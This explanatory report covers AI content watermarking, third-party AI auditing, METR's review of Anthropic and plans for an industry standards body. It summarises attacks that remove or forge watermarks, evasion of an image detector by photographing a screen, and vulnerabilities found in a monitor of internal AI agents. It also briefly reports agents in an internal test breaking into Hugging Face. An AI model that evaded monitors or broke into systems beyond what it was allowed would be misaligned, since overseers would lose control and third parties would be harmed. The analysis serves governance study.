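Google introduced its SynthID watermark in 2023 and had marked more than 20 billion items by the time it added a checker to its Gemini app. *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the total had passed 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, and *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (gen-ai.news, 2026) puts it at 180 billion items by October. TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create* reports that Nvidia, OpenAI, Kakao and ElevenLabs are also adopting it. These figures show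 rapid adoption, but not what share of all AI-generated content carries a mark.

The text version, SynthID-Text, chooses each word by a knockout tournament instead of a green list. The model draws several candidate words at random in the usual way, each one gets a score from the key, and the higher score wins each match. The detector recalculates the scores of the words in a text and averages them. The average should be unusually high if the text is marked. In the standard configuration, marking does not change the quality of a single answer, because the key replaces only the random numbers the model would have used anyway.

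Google has used the SynthID-Text watermark in Gemini since 2024. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that its new Claude models would use a version of it, and it has since extended the watermark to many older models. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, six of the older models may not reliably carry the watermark if a customer changes the settings that control how randomly they choose words. If the chat service used one of these models, an engineer could accidentally weaken the watermark while trying to make the answers livelier.

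### Editing, removal and forgery

The SynthID-Text watermark can be hard to detect even in unedited text. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the public version on two small open-weight models, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked texts. The detector found 39% of marked 200-token passages and 56–59% of marked 400-token passages. It did barely better than chance on code, because code leaves a model few choices for the next token and the samples were short.

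The test also measured whether watermarking makes the output worse, as many users complained in August. The watermark affected prose no more than an ordinary change of random numbers did. On code, one model's success rate fell by about three percentage points and the other's didn't measurably change. The companies' own systems may detect watermarks better or worse than this test did, since they may use other settings and Google's published software also includes a trained detector that the test left out.

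Light editing usually leaves a text watermark detectable if enough marked words remain. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, a 2023 study of green-list watermarks, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that after people had thoroughly paraphrased a text, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to detect the watermark, with a threshold that allowed one false alarm in 100,000. Translation does more damage, and Nemecek and colleagues conclude from earlier research that the watermark doesn't survive it.

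Deliberate attacks are even more effective. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Jovanović, Staab and Vechev removed and forged watermarks with an average success rate above 80%, for less than $50. They attacked green-list watermarks, not SynthID-Text, so these figures may not apply to Gemini or Claude. Forgery could do more harm than removal, because someone could put a company's watermark on a dangerous text that its model would have refused to write, or on a politician's genuine statement to make it look fake.

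There is less evidence here on images. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, found that Google's detector failed to flag a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image. The EBU also warns that heavy compression or editing could cause failures. One case doesn't give a failure rate, but photographing a screen takes no skill.

People can also avoid watermarking by using a model that doesn't apply it. The watermark is usually added by the software that picks each word, so someone who runs an open-weight model can leave it out.

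### Who should have the detector?

A public detector lets a newspaper reader check a suspicious picture. It also lets an attacker keep altering the picture and rechecking it until the detector no longer finds the mark. If the company keeps the detector secret, attackers can't test their changes this way, but everyone else has to trust the company's answers.

Access to detectors varies by company and type of content. On 7 October 2026, Google opened a standalone SynthID detector for images, video and audio to the public. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that it covers content from four companies and bars bulk queries. The ban on bulk queries should slow automated attacks, but someone with a single picture may need only a few attempts. Anthropic offers its text detector only to approved organisations, such as regulators, journalists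 and researchers, and to some business customers that must check their own output.

Restricting the text detector is reasonable while it makes so many errors. Suppose a university checks 1,000 short essays, 200 of them written by a watermarked model, and the detector performs as it did on 200-token passages in the test above. It would catch 78 of the 200 and wrongly flag 8 of the other 800. The students who wrote those 8 would have to appeal to the company whose detector was wrong or to the university that relied on it.

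The student might also have used the model only to tidy up the essay. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises the same concern about press releases that people draft and Claude cleans up. Anthropic replies that correcting grammar and punctuation changes too few words to leave much of a watermark. But a translation by Claude carries the full watermark, even if every idea in it came from a person.

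Secrecy also makes the companies' promises about privacy impossible to check. Anthropic says that its watermark can't identify a user. The published method embeds no information about the user, but a company that gave each customer a different key could trace a text by trying each key. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no outside test could show whether a company was doing this.

C2PA avoids part of this problem because checking a signature doesn't require the private key. Researchers have designed text watermarks with the same property. These would make forgery harder even with a public detector, but attackers could still use the detector to check whether they had removed the watermark.

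### The law in three places

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark generated content in a machine-readable form. The duty began on 2 August 2026, but an amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. California's legislature also delayed the start of its AI Transparency Act from January to 2 August 2026. China's labelling rules took effect in September 2025.

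| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must mark content | Providers of generative AI systems | Providers with more than a million monthly users | Providers of public services |
| Kinds of content | Images, audio, video and text | Images, audio and video | Images, audio, video and text |
| Hidden mark | Required | Required | Required, in the file's metadata |
| Visible label | For deepfakes and some text on public matters, from whoever publishes them | The provider must offer users the option | Required where content could mislead the public |
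| Checking | Providers must make content detectable | Providers must offer a free detection tool | Platforms must check metadata and label content |

The same chat service could therefore need a hidden watermark in Europe, a visible label in China and no marking under California's law, which does not cover text-only services. A common control would have to combine these requirements or leave some of them out.

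Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), image, audio, video and document files need both signed metadata and a hidden watermark, because neither is good enough alone. Free text needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that one of the experts who led the drafting said they had discussed this threshold with major providers because quality suffers in very short texts. At 200 tokens, the detector in the September test missed 61% of marked passages.

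### Adoption

Before the duty applied, few companies marked their content well. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators and found that 38% had adequate machine-readable marking and 8% had adequate deepfake labels. They attribute the low rates partly to commercial pressure, since many providers want to offer customers images without any sign of AI. By 2024 OpenAI had built a watermark for text but decided not to release it, partly because it was easy to get around and could burden people who don't write in their native language.

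The law has quickly changed this, at least on paper. The European Commission lists 95 signatories to the code's section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The European rule now also affects users outside Europe, because Anthropic has no durable way to limit the mark to Europe and so marks text worldwide.

Some users cancelled their Claude subscriptions in protest. A tool advertised as removing the watermark collected more than 10,000 endorsements on GitHub within a week, although nobody had shown that it worked. A company that had introduced the watermark alone might well have backed down. This supports the argument for sharing controls, because customers have less reason to leave if every major competitor has to use a watermark too.

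The code is voluntary, and its list of signatories doesn't include xAI, Midjourney, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 50 if they serve the European market, and each has to show the authorities that its own methods are adequate. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

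Article 50 also applies to open-source systems. But the code requires only that their developers advise users in the documentation not to remove metadata marks. As with safety filters, developers can probably do little more once people have the weights.

### A duty without a common test

The code requires low error rates but sets no numerical limit. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories test their marks against their own benchmarks, and the authorities may review the results. A provider can therefore choose the length of its test passages, which has a large effect on the score.

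The code also requires marks to withstand ordinary changes, including paraphrasing, repeated translation and filming a screen, "to the extent technically feasible". Current text watermarks don't survive translation, and Google's image detector missed an image photographed from a screen. Today's technology can't meet the requirement if it is read literally, so an assessor will have to decide how much failure to accept, as with ETSI's requirement that AI systems withstand attacks.

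No comparable audit seems to have measured compliance since August. Outsiders can check for C2PA records and run Google's public detector, but they can't measure how well a company's text watermark works. Nemecek and colleagues want companies to release matching outputs with and without the watermark, disclose their settings, and provide a detector that reports a score instead of a verdict. They argue that this evidence would cost little to produce. Disclosing the settings wouldn't reveal the key, so secrecy is a weak reason to withhold them.

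Each company's detector also recognises only marks made with a key it holds. Someone who finds a suspicious text may have to ask several providers, so the code requires signatories to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. This will make checking easier but could produce more false matches. If 20 providers each wrongly flag 1% of human texts, and their errors are independent, a human text checked against all of them has an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of at least one false match. To bring that down to 1%, each provider would have to cut its own rate to about 0.05%, which would make its detector miss more of the text its model generated.

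## Independent auditors and what they can verify

Providers test their own watermarks against benchmarks they choose, and much of what the public knows about other controls comes from the companies that run them. For example, the public learned that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers had missed eleven months of contractor traffic because Anthropic disclosed it. An independent auditor is supposed to find such gaps even when a company doesn't want to disclose them.

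### The chain of trust

Suppose the chat service tells its customers that an independent auditor has approved its weapons filter. Customers who rely on this are trusting a whole chain of people and documents, and each link can fail separately:

| Link | At the chat service | How someone could corrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | At most 1% of attempts get detailed help | Companies lobby for a limit they already meet |
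| Company's claim | The filter meets the limit | The claim covers only English, or only one of several products |
| Evidence | Test results, settings and logs | Staff pick the best test run, or show the auditor a stricter filter than the live one |
| Auditor | Examines the evidence and signs a report | The auditor softens the findings to keep the client |
| Accrediting body | Vouches for the auditor's competence and independence | It depends on fees from auditors and never checks their work |

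A single failure can make an auditor's approval worthless. For example, if the company gives an honest, skilled auditor last month's filter, the auditor will write an accurate report about a filter that is no longer in use. Checking the auditor's qualifications wouldn't reveal this, but attestation might, provided that the auditor rather than the company decides which version counts as approved.

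For some risks, auditors lack even a standard to apply and a claim to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" more confidently than the science supports. Companies seldom make structured safety claims that could be cleanly disproved, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. The weapons filter is easier to audit because testers can at least define and count attempts and successes.

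### What a frontier AI audit would cover

The most detailed proposal so far is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). It defines an audit as work in which a third party with "deep, secure access to non-public information" verifies a developer's claims about its safety and security, and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both are necessary because a developer that promises very little could keep its promises and still fall short of the standards.

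The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. It would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes safety decisions, because a model can cause harm even if it is never sold. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running in an internal test, so an audit limited to OpenAI's products would not have covered them.

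Most current assessments fall well short of this. Brundage and colleagues write that third parties mostly work from public information and public products. They often can't tell under what conditions a company ran a test, whether the result holds more widely, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad finding. When a company opens its records, it usually does so under a private contract and can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor publishes.

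The proposal is narrower than universal controls would require. It covers developers whose closed models are no more than a year behind the best, and only some of it applies to open-weight models. It leaves out companies like our chat service, which build on somebody else's model. But Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit of such a company would be fully credible only if the underlying model had also been audited. Even an excellent audit of the chat service's filter would not allow the service to vouch for its supplier.

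### Four levels of assurance

Audits can differ greatly in how much the auditor takes on trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which range from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that would withstand attempts to deceive the auditor.

| Level | What auditors examine | How far they rely on the company | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
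| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Heavily | The best of current practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company as well | Less, with more access to non-public information | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Little, since auditors check more claims directly | Not yet feasible |
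| AAL-4 | The same range, continuously | So little that they can rule out significant deception | Not yet feasible |

Auditors need more access at higher levels of audit. Depending on the audit, this may include access to the model's internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. For the most sensitive material, a few members of the audit team could read documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also analyse material that no auditor may see and report only a summary, although the auditors would need a way to check the AI system.

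At AAL-1, an auditor might test the chat service's filter thoroughly but accept the company's word that customers get the same one. If an engineer raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 the next day, the report would still look valid. At AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Automated monitoring would watch settings that change quickly, and a new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review. For the filter, this could be as simple as an approval that specifies the threshold and expires when it changes. This part of AAL-4 seems achievable long before the rest.

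Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out assessments or insure AI risks, so they may gain if audits become normal. Their diagnosis is still plausible, and an unusually deep review later in 2026 confirmed much of it.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR, which surveyed company safety frameworks, is a non-profit evaluator funded by donations. It once said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything. Its work in 2026 came much closer to an audit, and its access varied a lot between reviews.

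Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the dangers from AI agents inside their companies for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. For their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August risk report, so they could test the company's reasoning but not whether the facts in the report were true. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

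In its largest review, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this speedup, so somebody has to judge whether the company has crossed it, even though the speedup isn't a control like the weapons filter. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

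Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this was more access than METR had expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself, so it depended on the company's records being accurate. The review resembles AAL-2 in its use of non-public information, but it concentrated on one question and couldn't have ruled out deception.

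METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team wasn't unanimous, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was an index combining many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

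### What Anthropic's August report left out

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

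In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) summarises the policy's test as whether Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating the research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

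The public sentence in August was true, since the company's best estimate was below two. An auditor who checked only whether it was true would have passed it. METR could see the problem because it had read the private version and knew how much doubt the public wording left out. Auditors therefore need to see a company's internal estimates as well as the data behind its public claims.

The case also shows a weakness in the standard. Reasonable analyses of the same data give answers from 1.1 to 2.9, so they can't establish whether a company has crossed a threshold of two. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. A company could honestly disagree, and an auditor would have trouble proving it wrong.

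### Evidence that the public can't see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's account. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

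METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. If METR hadn't kept that right, readers might have assumed that the published benchmark analysis was the whole case. Readers still can't check the conclusion. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might reach a different conclusion.

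Anthropic said it removed the details because they could help other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is reasonable as far as it goes, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk that METR was assessing. But a company with the right to redact could also remove something merely embarrassing, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a shorter one. Somebody without a commercial interest could then judge whether each redaction was necessary.

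Besides redacting material, Anthropic also controlled the result by dropping a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. It did this midway through the audit, before METR had reached any conclusion. The company may have had a good reason, but if a company can withdraw questions from its own audit, it can avoid any answer it doesn't want.

METR has also examined a control directly. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its live systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

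An auditor who learns this much about several companies becomes a target too. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March. It also disclosed that in May attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. A standard that required deep audits would also need to set security requirements for the auditors.

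### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

In most industries, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports too many problems may lose the client to one who reports fewer. Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also want urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

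METR avoided the payment problem in the Anthropic review by taking no money, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. But it still needs companies to give it access, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect this access in future. One team member had also received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

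*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and METR's people are too close to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

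Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published a review that contradicted the impression left by Anthropic's August report. METR was evidently independent enough to publish that review. His point about authority is stronger, because METR saw only what Anthropic allowed it to see.

Anthropic has since widened that permission. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its employees, and that it was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. The METR employees will probably notice things that a visitor would miss, but they may also come to see their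 hosts as colleagues, which no disclosure of financial ties would reveal.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on whether changing an auditor's incentives works comes from a two-year experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions.

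Half the plants, chosen at random, kept the usual system. For the other half, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
2. They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate high enough to cover the real cost of the measurements.
3. An independent agency made unannounced return visits, called back-checks, to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
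4. In the second year, they linked auditors' pay to how well their readings matched the back-checks.

The usual system was largely corrupt. Duflo and colleagues compared audits with back-checks and found that 29% of audits under that system falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Plants could buy a report for $200 to $300, often less than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that some auditors never took any measurements.

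Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading falsely as within the limit. The improvement remained when the researchers compared the same auditors' work at both groups of plants, so it probably came from the new rules rather than from better auditors. Average emissions at the plants under the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

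The auditors in the corrupt system had to meet many of the conditions that people now propose for AI auditors. They needed technical qualifications and had to get a new certificate every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. These rules accomplished little while the plants chose and paid the auditors and hardly anyone checked the readings.

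### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries. They also introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, although they have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped.

Central payment should transfer most easily. Providers could pay into a common fund that hires the auditors, with contributions in proportion to their size. Random assignment is harder because it needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. Few teams can mount a serious adaptive attack on a frontier model, and a company is unlikely to open its most sensitive records to a randomly chosen auditor unless the law requires it.

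Back-checks work well for pollution because a second team can measure the same thing in the same place a couple of weeks later. A second team can also repeat a fixed test of the chat service's filter, if the company preserves the version the auditor tested. An adaptive test depends much more on the skill of the testers. If one team finds a bypass and another doesn't, the second may have been dishonest, less skilled or unlucky.

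How well back-checks deter cheating also depends on how many audits each auditor does. Suppose an auditor falsifies ten reports in a year, and each has an independent 20% chance of a back-check. The chance that at least one gets checked is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. An auditor whose only client is a large AI company would face only a 20% chance. Because there are so few frontier developers, a scheme would have to repeat part of every audit to deter cheating as strongly. For the many smaller companies that run chat services, random checks could work much as they did in Gujarat. Whoever collected the reports could also look for a suspicious number of attack success rates just under the 1% limit.

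Anthropic didn't pay for METR's review, but it controlled what METR could see and publish. Changing who pays therefore wouldn't have solved METR's main difficulties, and the Gujarat experiment didn't test a remedy for that control. The plants in Gujarat also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator could fine them or shut them down. An honest audit of an AI company will change less if nobody can act on it.

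### Checking the auditors

Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme is an attempt to vet the firms that test AI systems. Accreditation would help a small company like our chat service, which can't easily judge a testing firm's quality itself. The Cloud Security Alliance is developing auditing guidelines to accompany its AI Controls Matrix. Shared guidelines make it more likely that two auditors will ask for the same evidence of the same control. But the Matrix is voluntary, so a company can decline such an audit.

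Accreditation and a common checklist don't change who hires the auditor. Gujarat's certified auditors used a standard report format and still reported false readings. An accrediting body therefore needs to repeat some of the auditors' tests, or pay someone else to, and remove auditors whose results the repeat tests don't confirm.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of public companies. This new body would be a non-profit that could withdraw auditors' accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. The FRONTIER Act, a US bill, similarly proposes licensed verifiers, while the standards body that the AI companies are planning would certify auditors itself. If the companies also funded and governed that body, their conflict of interest would shift from choosing their own auditors to deciding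 who can work as an auditor.

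## An industry body to set the standards

A self-regulatory organisation is a body that an industry funds to set and enforce rules for its members, sometimes under government supervision. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning one for AI. It could write the common tests and pass marks that the existing catalogues lack, but it would have to discipline the companies that fund it.

### Why rivals might want a rule and then break it

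Suppose the chat service has one competitor, and each company would earn $10 million a year before paying for safeguards. A good filter and regular adaptive tests cost $3 million. A company that skips them makes a serious incident more likely, and customers and politicians would blame both companies for it. Say that each company that skips them costs both companies $2 million a year on average. The invented figures below are profits in millions of dollars, with the chat service's first:

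| | Competitor applies the controls | Competitor skips them |
|---|---|---|
| **Chat service applies the controls** | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| **Chat service skips them** | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

Whatever the competitor does, the chat service earns $1 million more by skipping the controls. The competitor is in the same position, so both skip them and earn $6 million each. If both applied the controls, each would earn $7 million, so they might welcome a common rule, though each would be tempted to break it.

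A penalty can remove the temptation if it costs a cheat more than $1 million on average. If inspectors catch one cheat in five, the fine has to exceed $5 million.

The table includes only the companies' own money. If skipping the controls cost each company $1 million instead of $2 million, both would earn $8 million by skipping them, more than the $7 million they could earn by using them. They would have no commercial reason to agree on a standard, however many people the filter might protect. An industry body can stop companies from undercutting each other, but it has little reason to set the standard as high as the public needs.

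### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States establish a standards body for frontier AI. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

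The industry would provide most of the funding, which would have to be enough to hire leading experts and pay for large-scale testing. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis added in an interview with Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*) that independent members should hold a majority.

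The body would choose a set of benchmarks and update it regularly. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether its weights were open or closed. Other models would be exempt. The process would then develop in two stages:

1. At first, developers would voluntarily share frontier models with the body up to 30 days before release.
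2. Once the tests had proved effective and robust, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market.

The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other serious dangers, as well as attempts by agents to get around their safeguards. The body would renew the tests regularly, "perhaps quarterly to start". It would at first design them in consultation with the developers and later write its own held-out tests. It could also coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough.

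Renewing the tests this often would deal with one of the main weaknesses of existing standards, that they age quickly. Thirty days is not much time for testing, since a full expert test can take several weeks, and "up to 30 days" would allow a developer to give testers much less.

The proposal also leaves gaps. A review before release would have missed the research model involved in the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI never intended to release it. Our chat service would be exempt too. Its supplier's model might have to pass review, but nobody would test the service's own filter.

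Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepts the practical case for starting with voluntary reviews but wants a precise timetable for making them mandatory. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI*, reports that Bengio also wants independent audits of whether companies meet the body's standards. Without a timetable, developers that don't want mandatory reviews could keep arguing that the tests aren't yet robust.

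### An agency with a veto or an evaluator without one

Hassabis's two main rivals had published their own plans in June. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes AI regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Third parties would test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could block or reverse a release based on the results, but only for those dangers and with protections against political favouritism.

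OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes mandatory evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, before developers release the most capable models. CAISI could recommend changes but not stop a release. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

| | Hassabis | Amodei | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | An industry-funded body, with federal help | A federal agency, or private testers it authorises | CAISI |
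| Which models | Those above a benchmark threshold | Those above a threshold of computing power | The most capable |
| Is testing mandatory? | Not at first | Yes | Yes, once CAISI has the capacity |
| Can a bad result stop a release? | Only in the second stage | Yes | No |

A threshold based on computing power is easier to apply, because a developer knows before training whether a model will exceed it. But it can miss an unusually capable small model. Benchmarks measure ability more directly, though a developer could avoid testing by training its model to score just below the threshold.

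OpenAI's plan would do less than Amodei's to stop a dangerous release, but more than Hassabis's to reveal what happens inside companies. It would require periodic assessments by certified outsiders, covering powerful models that companies use internally. Its weakest point is the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. Kahn reports that CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months. The institute also warns that the plan would override state laws on frontier safety, possibly before the federal tests that should replace them exist.

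David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, preferred Hassabis's idea to direct government regulation. He dismissed a federal agency as "a DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licences. He told critics that models would wait in long queues for approval while China imposed no such constraint, according to Fortune (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Congress has moved closer to Amodei's position, with three bills that would let the government block dangerous models.

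### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most other public details of the plan come from The Information's unnamed sources, who said the companies tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

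The fullest summary of their account is by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, for a Chinese financial news site. SAFA would have four tasks:

1. Support tests by third parties before a model's release.
2. Write rules for reporting safety and security incidents.
3. Specify what companies must do to carry out their existing voluntary promises.
4. Set qualifications for independent auditors.

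The third task would be especially useful for a common standard, since a minimum number of attempts and hours of adaptive testing could replace a vague promise such as "we test our safeguards". The working group hasn't settled whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members think CAISI lacks the resources and want SAFA to add to CAISI's tests, but nobody has decided how the two would divide the work.

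The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. In July, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House was considering one under the SEC and that the Treasury Secretary had helped develop the plan. The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled. Stan reports that it didn't win enough support inside the administration. 李 attributes the failure to public opposition from Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang. Both accounts may be true, and both come from anonymous sources. The White House then reportedly told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

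The same sources named possible leaders, including former officials from both parties, but said the working group hadn't approached all of them. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June, about becoming chief executive. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, is a possible scientific adviser. If SAFA certified auditors, she would have to stay out of any decision about METR.

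The three companies also hadn't decided who could join SAFA, and Meta and many open-source developers weren't expected to be in the first round of evaluations. No one had set out what SAFA could do to a company that broke its rules. SAFA was still a plan in early December, with no launch announced.

### Deadlines that may arrive before the standard

On 29 September, while SAFA was taking shape, the White House got Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI to sign a one-page accord that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to use independent auditors and to try to keep their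 AI tools from breaking into other systems.

On 3 December the White House added deadlines. By the end of the year, each company should have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have "minimum internal standards" for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

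This order of events makes a common standard harder to achieve. SAFA may not exist by 31 January, so each company will probably write its own minimum standard and choose an auditor to check it. A company that has built its controls around its own standard will have a reason to press SAFA to adopt it.

### How other industries' bodies performed

Four older schemes differ in ways that are useful for judging SAFA:

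| Scheme | Can companies stay out? | Who checks them? | What can a failing company lose? | Is there a regulator behind it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO (US nuclear plants) | Not in practice | Its own staff and experts from other plants | Standing with its peers and cheaper insurance | Yes, with power to close a plant |
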